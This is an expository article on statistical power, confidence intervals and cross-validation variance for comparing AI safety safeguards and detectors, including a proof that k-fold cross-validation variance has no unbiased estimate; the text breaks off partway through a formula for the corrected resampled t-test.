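# Statistical power and uncertainty when comparing AI safety methods

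## What it means to say that one safety method beats another

A safety method is any change meant to make an AI system behave more safely, such as further safety training, a filter on what users type, or a detector that catches harmful outputs. To compare two methods, researchers usually send a set of harmful requests to the system under each one and have a judge, either a person or another AI model, decide whether each response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that draw a response the judge considers harmful. Researchers rank methods by this rate, and lower is better.

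The sets of requests used to compare safety methods are small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reports that common public safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and lists papers that used subsets of as few as 40. With so few prompts, a gap between two methods may be due to chance. Statistical analysis cannot determine whether it was, but it can estimate how large a gap chance would often produce and how large a real difference the experiment was able to detect.

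Suppose a company has two safeguards, A and B, for the same chatbot. Testers send the same 300 harmful prompts through each. Safeguard A fails on 30 of them (10 percent) and safeguard B on 21 (7 percent). B certainly did better on those prompts, with those responses and that judge. But the company's users will send other prompts, and the test leaves open whether B is better on those too.

### From 300 prompts to all the others

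The measured number is an estimate, and statisticians call the quantity it estimates the estimand. For safeguard A, the estimate is 10 percent. The estimand is the share of all harmful prompts of this kind on which A would fail, and nobody ever observes that share.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to attack success rates and separates three claims that researchers tend to conflate. "B failed less often in this test" is a description. "B fails less often in general" is an inference from estimates to estimands. "B is safer" is an evaluation, which needs a further argument that the estimand is a valid measure of safety.

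Inferring from the prompts in the test to prompts outside it requires some assumption about how the two are linked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the test questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language version of the same work, calls this population the "question universe". The assumption is an idealisation, because people write or collect harmful prompts rather than sampling them at random. But without some such assumption, the company can draw conclusions only about the 300 prompts in the test.

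NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy is enough for some purposes, but a company choosing a safeguard needs to know accuracy on the wider population. That estimate is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for the benchmark's questions but not for the wider population.

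### The ordinary test

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a failure rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives 1.7 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B. The difference between the two rates carries the error of both. If the two sets of results are independent, the formula that Miller gives is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{300} + \frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{300}} \approx 0.023.$$

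So the gap is 3 points, and chance alone typically moves such a gap by about 2.3 points.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from −1.5 to +7.5 points. The data are compatible with B being much better than A or slightly worse. If the procedure's assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals it produces over many repetitions will contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against the common reading that one particular interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value.

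The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if A and B were equally good and every other assumption of the test were correct. Here the observed gap is 1.32 standard errors, which gives p ≈ 0.19. Because the calculation assumes that A and B are equally good, the p-value is not the probability that they are.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is at most 0.05. This convention aims to hold the false positive rate, which is how often a test reports a difference when there is none, at 5 percent. The difference in the example is not significant, but that does not show that the safeguards are equal. Greenland and colleagues point out that data with a large p-value would not be unusual under many hypotheses besides the one tested. In the example, a true advantage of 6 points for B fits the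 results about as well as no advantage, and an advantage of 3 points fits them better than either.

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a stated size if that difference is real. Suppose the true failure rates are 10 percent for A and 7 percent for B, the same 3-point difference the company observed. The company's experiment, with 300 prompts and this test, would then have only about a 26 percent chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05.

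*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the minimum detectable effect as the same calculation in reverse. The researcher fixes the power, usually at 80 percent, and solves for the smallest true difference that the design would detect that often. In the example, this is roughly 6 points, so Safeguard B would have had to reduce the failure rate from 10 percent to about 4 percent for the experiment to detect the improvement reliably. Detecting a 3-point difference would require several times as many prompts.

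Some studies use this test, sometimes with good reason. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examined whether AI agents that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid harmful actions through software tools. It used the test to compare prompt conditions, with about 252 results per model and condition. The minimum detectable effect was 10 to 13 points, and the study's larger effects were well above that, at 21 to 57 points. (Chance error is greater when the failure rate is near one half than when it is near a tenth, so samples of similar size can have very different minimum detectable effects.) The 252 results came from three runs of the same scenarios, so they are less informative than 252 separate cases. When only one run was kept, 13 of the 16 comparisons that had been significant after correction for multiple testing remained significant, and the three that did not had the smallest effects.

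The ordinary test is flawed for comparing A and B because it treats their results as if they came from unrelated prompts. Both safeguards faced the same 300 prompts, and a paired analysis, which compares the results prompt by prompt, can lead to a different conclusion even though the totals are the same.

### Where chance enters

The standard error above is meant to capture random variation from several sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two of them: data noise, which comes from which prompts happened to be in the test, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same prompt differently each time. The two variances add up. Asking every prompt ten times shrinks the prediction noise but not the data noise. To reduce data noise, a researcher has to use more prompts or a comparison in which part of it cancels.

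Prediction noise exists because language models pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts did not always get the same label of refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Changing the temperature caused some of this variation, but 12 to 24 percent of prompts still changed label when only the seed varied at the highest temperature. A second run of the same 300 prompts through safeguard A might well give 27 or 34 failures.

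Training is a third source. When the safety method is a training recipe, each run yields a slightly different model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained models further on ordinary instruction data and repeated each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produced harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82, though randomness in the models' answers probably accounts for part of the gap. If a team trains only one model with each recipe, testing on more prompts will compare those two models more precisely, but it can't establish which recipe is better, because another run of either recipe could score differently.

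Finally, a model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same response at different times. One model showed 81 label changes at temperature zero, where its answers should hardly vary, and Larsen traced at least 9 of them to the judge alone.

### Error that more prompts do not remove

The errors described so far are chance errors, which raise a score on one occasion and lower it on another. Repeating the part of the experiment they come from reduces them, but slowly, since halving a standard error takes four times the data. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time, so a larger sample does not reduce it.

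The wording of a judge's instructions can change the measured harm rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them all to one judge model. The measured harm rate of one tested system ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, a difference of 24.2 points, which is eight times the gap between A and B. Each testing team applies one wording to every response, so the effect of that wording does not average out. If the judge also errs more often on one safeguard's outputs than on the other's, it can make equally good safeguards appear to differ, as Chouldechova and colleagues show.

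The choice of prompt set also changes the estimand, because different sets represent different populations of prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Its harm rate was well below the original model's on one set of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench, but above it on another, BeaverTails-Intent. Using ten times as many prompts of either kind would narrow the intervals around these results but would not reconcile them.

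In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists three requirements for drawing conclusions about deployment from a test: enough data to tell signal from sampling noise, test prompts that represent those met in use, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Standard errors and power calculations address only the first, so a confidence interval is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues illustrate this with a test of 150 prompts in which 75 attacks succeed. The 95 percent interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent, and they expect the real uncertainty to be larger.

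### Finished systems and training recipes

The comparison of A and B has a fixed-prompt design, in which two finished systems face a set list of prompts and the question is which does better. Much of the research on detectors uses cross-validation instead. A researcher has one small labelled dataset, say 200 model responses marked honest or deceptive, and has to use it both to train a detector and to measure its performance. The two designs reflect a distinction that Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) make in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* between comparing trained predictors and comparing learning algorithms. For a learning algorithm, the estimand is its average performance over all the training sets of a given size that it might have received, and over its own internal randomness.

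Testing a detector on the examples that trained it would flatter it. Setting aside 40 of the 200 responses for the test avoids this, but a score from 40 cases is very noisy. Cross-validation gets round the problem by rotating the part that it sets aside. In the five-fold version the researcher shuffles the 200 responses, splits them into five folds of 40, and trains five detectors from scratch. The results might look like this:

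| Round | Trains on folds | Tests on fold | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 34 of 40 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 36 of 40 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 32 of 40 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 35 of 40 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 33 of 40 |

The average is 85 percent. Each response served as a test case once, and no detector was tested on responses it was trained on. The average estimates how well this way of training works with 160 examples, rather than the performance of any one of the five detectors.

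Safety papers use cross-validation for different purposes. *Rift* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small language model to recognise lies. It used four-fold cross-validation within one subject area to set a ceiling for how well the classifier could transfer to other subjects. Larsen used five folds to test whether surface features of a prompt, such as word length, predict that a model will waver on it.

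The five scores in the table are not independent, so we cannot compute a standard error from their spread as if they were. Any two of the training sets share 120 of their 160 responses, and each response that tests one detector helps to train the other four. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that confidence intervals that ignore this overlap can be far too narrow. The formula used for A and B, whose prompts are at least roughly independent of one another, has no equally simple counterpart here.

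### The cost of a wrong answer

If B is no better than A and the company adopts it because of a lucky test result, the company pays for a useless change and believes itself safer than it is. If B is really 3 percentage points better and the company drops it because p was 0.19, about 30,000 more of every million harmful attempts will succeed than would have with B.

The usual conventions, a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power, accept a 20 percent chance of missing a real difference but only a 5 percent chance of finding one that doesn't exist. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which concerns studies of how much an AI system adds to a malicious user's abilities, argues that safety work should reverse this priority because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. It asks for at least 95 percent power, and it asks anyone who claims safety from a non-significant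 result to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand. The equivalence requirement applies equally to safeguards. Suppose B were a cheaper replacement for A, and the 300 prompts had shown "no significant difference". A test this weak would probably give that result even if B were a few points worse.

Small experiments can still be justified. Beyer and colleagues, who want larger datasets, concede that attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and that 50 prompts can be plenty when the effect is very large. When the effect is modest, however, separate teams can seem to contradict each other. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80 percent power, one will be statistically significant and the other won't about one time in three. The comparison of A and B has 26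 percent power, so two independent teams would both detect B's advantage about 7 percent of the time.

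## Mathematical proof: why the variance of cross-validation has no unbiased estimate

The detector in the five-fold example judged 85 percent of its 200 responses correctly, but that figure came without a standard error because the five fold scores behind it depend on one another. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula using only the errors from one run of cross-validation can give an unbiased estimate of the variance of such a figure for every distribution of the data.

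An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the experiment, each with fresh data, equals the true value. The usual formula for the variance of an average is unbiased when the results being averaged are independent. The proof that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for cross-validation uses little more than school algebra, and it also shows how large the usual formula's error is.

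### Three kinds of pairs

Take $n$ examples and split them into $K$ folds of $m = n/K$ examples each. Write $e_i$ for the error on example $i$, judged by the detector that trained without that example's fold: 1 if the detector is wrong and 0 if it is right, or any other measure of loss. The cross-validation score is the average

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

Its expected value $\mu$ is the average error of detectors trained in this way on $n-m$ examples. The same algebra applies when comparing two learning algorithms if $e_i$ is the difference between their losses on example $i$.

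The variance of an average of $n$ terms is the sum of the covariances of all ordered pairs of terms, divided by $n^2$. (Covariance measures how much two quantities tend to be high or low together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance.) With 200 examples there are 40,000 such pairs, but Bengio and Grandvalet show that their covariances take only three values. The examples are independent draws from one population, and their order doesn't affect the algorithm's output, so a pair's covariance depends only on whether the pair is one example taken twice, two examples from the same fold, or two from different folds.

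- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single error.
- $\omega$ is the covariance of two errors in the same fold. One detector produced both, so if its training data happened to be poor, both errors become more likely.
- $\gamma$ is the covariance of two errors in different folds. Two detectors produced them, but the training sets of these detectors share $K-2$ folds, and each of the two examples helped to train the detector that judged the other.

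Each of the $n$ errors pairs with itself once, with $m-1$ others in its own fold and with $n-m$ errors elsewhere. Adding up the covariances and dividing by $n^2$ gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

Suppose the 200 responses are now split into ten folds of 20, with $\sigma^2 = 0.16$ (the variance of a right-or-wrong error when the detector is wrong 20 percent of the time), $\omega = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.0005$. These values are invented to show how the parts add up.

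| Pair | Ordered pairs | Covariance | Contribution to the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error with itself | 200 | 0.16 | 0.000800 |
| Two errors in the same fold | 3,800 | 0.001 | 0.000095 |
| Two errors in different folds | 36,000 | 0.0005 | 0.000450 |
| All pairs | 40,000 | | 0.001345 |

The true standard error is the square root of the total, about 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. Although $\gamma$ is 320 times smaller than $\sigma^2$, it accounts for a third of the variance because nine in ten pairs span two folds.

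### Four conditions on three weights

Estimates of a variance normally combine squares and products of the observed values. Consider any estimate of this quadratic kind, a weighted sum of the squares $e_i^2$ and the products $e_i e_j$. A square has expected value $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$. A product of two errors has expected value $\omega + \mu^2$ if they share a fold and $\gamma + \mu^2$ if they do not. Let the weights on the squares add up to $a$, those on the same-fold products to $b$ and those on the different-fold products to $c$. The expected value of the whole estimate is then

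$$a(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2) = a\sigma^2 + b\omega + c\gamma + (a+b+c)\mu^2 .$$

An unbiased estimate needs this to equal the variance of $\hat\mu$ whatever the values of $\sigma^2$, $\omega$, $\gamma$ and $\mu$. Matching the first three coefficients requires

$$a = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad b = \frac{m-1}{n}, \qquad c = \frac{n-m}{n},$$

and since $\mu^2$ does not appear in the variance, $a+b+c$ must be zero. But the three fractions add up to 1, so no quadratic estimate is unbiased.

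An estimate with the correct three coefficients has an expected value equal to the variance plus $\mu^2$. At an error rate of 20 percent, $\mu^2$ is 0.04, about thirty times the variance in the table. The estimate is in effect the square of the cross-validation score, and turning it into an estimate of the variance would require subtracting $\mu^2$, which is unknown. If the results were independent, the product of two different errors could be subtracted instead, because its expected value would be exactly $\mu^2$. In cross-validation, the expected value of every such product also includes $\omega$ or $\gamma$.

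A significance test assumes that two algorithms are equally good, but this assumption does not help. It sets $\mu$ to zero and removes the condition on $a+b+c$, yet the resulting estimate is the square of the observed difference. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error would then give 1 or −1 whatever the data.

So far the argument covers only quadratic estimates. According to *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016), Nadeau and Bengio proved in 2003 that no estimate made of linear and quadratic terms is unbiased when the splits are random. To cover other estimates, Bengio and Grandvalet write the estimate as a Taylor series in the errors, with a constant and linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-order terms. The expected value of a cubic term depends on third moments, such as the average of $e_i e_j e_k$, and the variance of $\hat\mu$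 contains no third moments. For the estimate's expected value to equal the variance under every distribution, the coefficients of the cubic terms must therefore be zero, and so must the constant and the coefficients of the linear and higher-order terms. An unbiased estimate would have to be quadratic, and the earlier argument shows that no quadratic estimate is unbiased.

This step assumes that the estimate has a Taylor series and that the moments can vary independently. The second assumption fails when errors can only be 0 or 1, because $e_i^2$ then equals $e_i$, which ties $\sigma^2$ to $\mu$. Even then, the contradiction still holds for quadratic estimates, because matching the coefficients of $\omega$ and $\gamma$ leaves an extra $\mu^2$ in the estimate's expected value.

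Bengio and Grandvalet also describe the problem geometrically. The 200 errors carry the same information as 200 uncorrelated quantities, of which 190 describe how errors differ within folds, nine describe how the fold averages differ from one another, and one is the overall average. The variances of the first two groups can be estimated from the spread within each group, but the overall average is a single number, with no spread from which to estimate its variance.

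Shuffling the responses into new folds and running cross-validation again does not give a second independent average, because it reuses the same 200 responses. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, show that the spread across such repeated runs measures only the variation caused by the splitting. For K-fold cross-validation with well-behaved algorithms, this variation becomes negligible relative to the total variance as the dataset grows, so a researcher who used the spread as the standard error would greatly overstate the result's precision.

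### The error in the usual formula

Many researchers treat the $K$ fold averages as independent and calculate the variance of their mean in the ordinary way:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar e_k - \hat\mu\right)^2 ,$$

where $\bar e_k$ is the average error in fold $k$. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, proves that the bias of this estimate is exactly $-\gamma$.

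The reason is that each fold average has variance $(\sigma^2 + (m-1)\omega)/m$, and any two fold averages have covariance $\gamma$. Whatever moves all the averages up or down together leaves their spread unchanged, so the spread reflects their variance minus their covariance. After division by $K$, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 + (m-1)\omega}{n} - \frac{\gamma}{K},$$

while the true variance is the same first term plus $(1 - 1/K)\gamma$. The difference is $\gamma$. In terms of the proof, the usual formula gets rid of $\mu^2$ by giving the different-fold products a total weight of $-m/n$ where they need $(n-m)/n$.

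In the example, the estimate averages 0.001345 − 0.0005 = 0.000845, which gives a standard error of about 0.029 instead of 0.037. A 95 percent confidence interval would extend 5.7 points to either side of the score when it should extend 7.2. Even if the estimate always equaled its average, the interval would contain the true value only about 88 percent of the time, and a test based on it would have a false positive rate of about 12 percent.

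### How large the bias can be

The data from one run cannot determine $\gamma$. Bengio and Grandvalet derive the limits that $\sigma^2$ and $\omega$ place on it, which are wide. With the values in the example, $\gamma$ could be anywhere from about −0.001 to 0.009, and the true standard error anywhere from zero to 9.5 points. At the upper end, the usual formula would give a variance of zero on average. If $\gamma$ were negative, the formula would overstate the variance.

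Yousef expects $\gamma$ to be positive in practice, because detectors trained on similar data tend to behave alike. He also conjectures that the bias vanishes as the dataset grows, since earlier simulations suggest that $\gamma$ is inversely proportional to $n$. But the variance of the score also falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so the bias can remain the same share of the variance. In the example, that share is 37 percent.

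Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three parts by simulating ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression on 30 variables. Without outliers, $\gamma$ contributed a lot in small samples but little in large ones. They then drew about 5 percent of the examples from a distribution with 100 times the variance. With these outliers, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as $\sigma^2$, even with 20 examples per model parameter.

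O'Connell and Speiser offer an explanation of when the covariances fade. Their exact formula for the variance, of which Bengio and Grandvalet's is a special case, separates the effect an example has when it is tested from the effect it has on the models it helps to train. If an algorithm minimises a smooth loss and the researcher reports that loss, small changes in the training data barely affect the expected result, because the fitted model is at the minimum of the loss curve, where the curve is flat. The training effects then disappear from the leading part of the variance. The regression in the simulation met this condition because it minimised and reported squared error.

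A typical detector is trained to minimise one loss and scored on another. Logistic regression, for example, minimises a loss based on the logarithm of the predicted probabilities, while papers usually report the share of correct answers. O'Connell and Speiser study a similar mismatch, in which a simple smoothing classifier is scored by the squared error of its probabilities. They calculate that, in this case, a formula that ignores the effects of training omits 45 percent of the leading part of the variance.

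Changing the number of folds does not make an unbiased estimate possible. Leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single example, has no same-fold pairs, but the remaining conditions still contradict one another. O'Connell and Speiser also prove that under fairly general conditions the leading part of the variance is the same for every $K$. This contradicts the common belief that more folds make the score more variable because the training sets overlap more.

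A biased estimate can still be useful, and the theorem sets no minimum on the bias in a particular application. Yousef derived an alternative estimate from influence functions, which measure how much the score changes when the weight of each example changes slightly. To his surprise, the usual estimates did better in his simulations. The corrected resampled t-test also has some bias, since it replaces the unknown correlation between splits with a guess based on the sizes of the training and test sets.

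The theorem also applies only to estimates calculated from the $n$ errors of one run. A researcher who can do more training can instead use nested cross-validation. O'Connell and Speiser describe another option, which is to model the population from the data, draw new datasets from the model and repeat the whole procedure on each. This method captures every part of the variance, but only as accurately as the model describes the population.

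### Stable algorithms

An assumption about the learning algorithm can replace the missing information. The most useful assumption is stability, which means roughly that no single training example matters much. According to *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025), the trained models need not resemble one another, as long as their losses change little when a few examples are removed from the training set.

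*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into confidence intervals. The paper considers how much the loss on a test example changes when one training example is replaced with a fresh one, after subtracting any change in the model's average loss. Its condition, called loss stability, is that the mean square of this difference shrinks faster than $\sigma_n^2/n$, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the expected loss across test examples. If this condition holds and extreme losses are not too common, the error of the cross-validation score approximately follows a normal distribution in large samples. The paper gives two consistent estimates of this error's variance, meaning that the ratio of each estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the dataset grows.

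When each prediction is scored as right or wrong, one of these estimates is $\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/n$, the formula that gave the standard errors of safeguards A and B. It would give the detector with 85 percent accuracy a standard error of 2.5 percentage points and a 95 percent interval from about 80 to 90 percent.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because a consistent estimate can be biased at every finite sample size. The interval also targets a different quantity, which Bayle and colleagues call the k-fold test error. This is the average true error rate of the five detectors trained in this particular run, whereas Bengio and Grandvalet's $\mu$ is an average over all the training sets that the researcher might have drawn. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) treats both as legitimate quantities to estimate.

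If the 200 responses happen to make poor training data, the k-fold test error rises along with the measured error, so the interval does not have to account for that source of variation. With the ten-fold values in the table, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.028, compared with 0.037 for $\mu$. O'Connell and Speiser confirm that such an interval is valid for $\mu$ only if the training effects are negligible. A claim that one training recipe is better than another is about $\mu$, so the interval may be too narrow to support it.

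The intervals worked well in experiments for their own target, the k-fold test error. Bayle and colleagues drew 500 training sets of each of several sizes from large datasets on particle physics and flight delays, and applied ten-fold cross-validation to stable versions of common algorithms. The 95 percent intervals contained this error about as often as they should and were narrower than the alternatives. Tests based on the same theory kept their false positive rate below 5 percent and had the most power. However, even the smallest training sets had 700 examples, several times the detector's 200, and the theory describes what happens as training sets grow.

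Some older intervals have guarantees at any sample size, but they rely on loose inequalities. Bayle and colleagues tried one on a regression problem and found it at least 91 times as wide as their own interval.

The approach is less dependable for comparing two algorithms than for assessing one. When Bayle and colleagues weakened the regularisation of a neural network (the penalty that keeps its weights small) and let the trees in a random forest grow deeper, the false positive rate rose above 5 percent for every comparison test except one based on a single split into training and test data. The intervals for each of these less stable algorithms individually remained accurate. Two algorithms often make similar errors on the same examples, so the difference between their losses varies much less than either loss does. An instability that is negligible relative to the variance of either loss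 can therefore be serious relative to the variance of the difference.

In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, three of the four researchers (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) later proved that this can happen even when the data satisfy every textbook assumption. They compared two versions of the Lasso with slightly different penalties. The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Each version was stable, but the comparison between them was unstable if at least one variable had no true effect. Relative to the variance of the difference, the instability grew at least as fast as the square root of the sample size, so collecting more data did not remove it. In simulations with up to 100,000 examples, the intervals for the difference remained too narrow.

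Ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, did not have the problem in their simulations, and they make no claim about other algorithms. But two versions of a detector that differ in a single setting are similar enough that the stability of their comparison needs checking. They also offer a safe substitute, which is to calculate a 97.5 percent interval for each algorithm and then take the lowest and highest differences that the two intervals allow. If the separate intervals are valid, the resulting range covers the true difference at least 95 percent of the time in large samples. It can be much wider than necessary because it ignores that both algorithms were tested on the same examples.

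### Smaller training sets

K-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimate of its variance because no two of its errors are independent, but a different design can produce independent errors. Suppose each detector trains on $g$ examples and is tested on one more. Two errors are independent if the $g+1$ examples behind one are all different from the $g+1$ behind the other, which takes $2g+2$ examples. The product of two such errors has expected value $\mu^2$, so it provides the unbiased estimate of $\mu^2$ that k-fold cross-validation lacks.

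Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013) build on this in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*. Their score is an average over every choice of $g$ training examples and one test example, which makes it a U-statistic. They prove that its variance has an unbiased estimate if $n \ge 2g+2$, and that their estimate has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. The result covers only deterministic algorithms, so it excludes networks whose training depends on a random seed.

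K-fold cross-validation never meets the condition, because its training sets contain at least half the data. Even two-fold cross-validation is two examples short. Its two training sets do not overlap, but each is the test set for the other, so $\gamma$ need not be zero.

With 200 responses, $g$ can be at most 99, whereas ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180. The score therefore measures detectors trained on 99 responses, which are probably worse than detectors trained on 180, and the method that does better with 99 responses may not do better with 180. There are also far too many possible splits to try them all, so Fuchs and colleagues approximate the averages with random draws.

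Fuchs and colleagues tried the method on 62 samples of colon tissue, each with measurements of 2,000 genes, to compare two penalty settings for a classifier that separates tumours from normal tissue. The condition allowed training sets of up to 30 samples. They chose 26, because the variance estimate is more reliable when there are more samples than the condition requires, and used 100,000 draws for each of the 29 averages in the calculation. The error rates of the two settings differed by an estimated 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 35 points in favour of one setting to 7 points in favour of the other. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19), even though they had picked these two settings because a first look at the same data showed a gap of more than 10 points.

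## Simulation: which tests of cross-validated results hold up

The impossibility theorem rules out a variance formula that is unbiased for every distribution, but a test based on a biased formula can still be usable. Researchers can check a test by simulation. They take two learning methods that are equally good, draw hundreds of fresh datasets and apply the test to each. Any difference it reports is a false alarm, so the share of datasets on which it reports one estimates its false positive rate. Repeating the simulation with two methods that are not equally good estimates the test's power.

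In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, Nadeau and Bengio compared a classification tree, which sorts examples by a series of simple questions, with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example. To make the two methods equally good, they deliberately distorted the measure of similarity until nearest neighbour did no better than the tree. The measured false positive rate is itself subject to chance error. With the 500 datasets they drew, a test whose true rate is 10 percent will usually show a rate between 7 and 13 percent.

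### Dietterich's five tests

Nadeau and Bengio took the distortion trick from Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), which compared five tests on small datasets. Dietterich counts two algorithms as equally good if they are equally likely to misclassify a random new example after training on a random training set of a given size. A sound test has to account for mislabelled data and for random variation in the test examples, the training examples and the algorithm itself.

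Dietterich first evaluated the tests in an idealised simulation, then with real learning algorithms on realistic data. He left the resampled t-test out of the second stage because it did so badly in the simulation.

| Test | Data it uses | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions | One split, two error rates | Too many in some simulated cases, acceptable on realistic data | Low |
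| McNemar's test | One split, only the examples that exactly one classifier gets wrong | Few | Reasonable |
| Resampled t-test | Many random splits | Far too many | Not measured on realistic data |
| Cross-validated t-test | Ten folds | Somewhat too many | Highest |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation | Acceptable | Slightly above McNemar's |

The difference of two proportions is the ordinary test that gave p ≈ 0.19 for safeguards A and B. The cross-validated t-test is the test most people would apply to fold scores by default. Its lead in power is partly misleading, because a test that gives significant results too readily will also detect more of the real differences.

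The 5×2 test was Dietterich's own proposal. The researcher splits the data in half, trains both methods on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. Doing this five times with fresh shuffles gives ten differences in error rate, $d_{i1}$ and $d_{i2}$ for repetition $i$. Within a repetition the two training sets don't overlap, so the gap between the two differences is a fairly honest measure of chance variation. The repetition's variance is $s_i^2 = (d_{i1}-d_{i2})^2/2$, and the test statistic is

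$$t = \frac{d_{11}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} s_i^2}},$$

which the researcher compares with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

The numerator uses only one of the ten differences, so the same results can give ten different values of $t$, depending on which half the researcher happened to call the first. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed this problem and replaced the numerator with a combination of all ten squared differences. In Alpaydin's simulations, the new version had fewer false positives and more power.

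Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once, and the 5×2 test for those that can be run ten times. McNemar's test uses a single training set, so it can't measure how much the result depends on that set. This matters when comparing two ways of training a detector, but not when comparing safeguards A and B, which are finished systems. Nadeau and Bengio later found that a t-test on a single split, a close relative of McNemar's test, detected differences too often.

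The 5×2 test does vary the training set, but each detector learns from only half the data. With 200 labelled responses, the test compares detectors trained on 100. Dietterich assumes that the gap between two algorithms changes slowly with the amount of training data. This is often reasonable, but Eve and colleagues give a counterexample. They trained two image classifiers to recognise cancer in tissue scans, and DenseNet121 did better than MobileNetV2 with 24 training images but worse with 240.

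### Correcting for overlap

Nadeau and Bengio kept the resampled t-test and repaired its variance. Suppose a researcher makes $J$ random splits of the data and records the difference between two detectors on each. Let every difference have variance $V$, and let any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average $\bar d$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = V\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right).$$

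The researcher doesn't know $V$ and has only $S^2$, the sample variance of the $J$ differences. Like the spread of the fold averages, it misses the shared part of the variance, so its expected value is $V(1-\rho)$. Dividing one expression by the other gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\mathrm{E}[S^2].$$

The ordinary t-test uses $1/J$ alone, which is correct only if $\rho$ is zero.

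To fill in $\rho$, Nadeau and Bengio make a deliberately crude approximation. They suppose that a detector's error on a response depends on the response and on the number of training examples, but not on which examples they were. Two test scores are then correlated only because their test sets share some responses. If each test set has $n_{te}$ of the $n$ responses, two random test sets share a fraction $n_{te}/n$ on average, and this fraction is the correlation. With $n_{tr}$ for the size of the training set, $\rho = n_{te}/(n_{tr}+n_{te})$, so $\rho/(1-\rho)$ simplifies to $n_{te}/n_{tr}$. The corrected resampled t-test is therefore

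$$t = \frac{\bar d}{S\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{te}}{n_{tr}}}},$$

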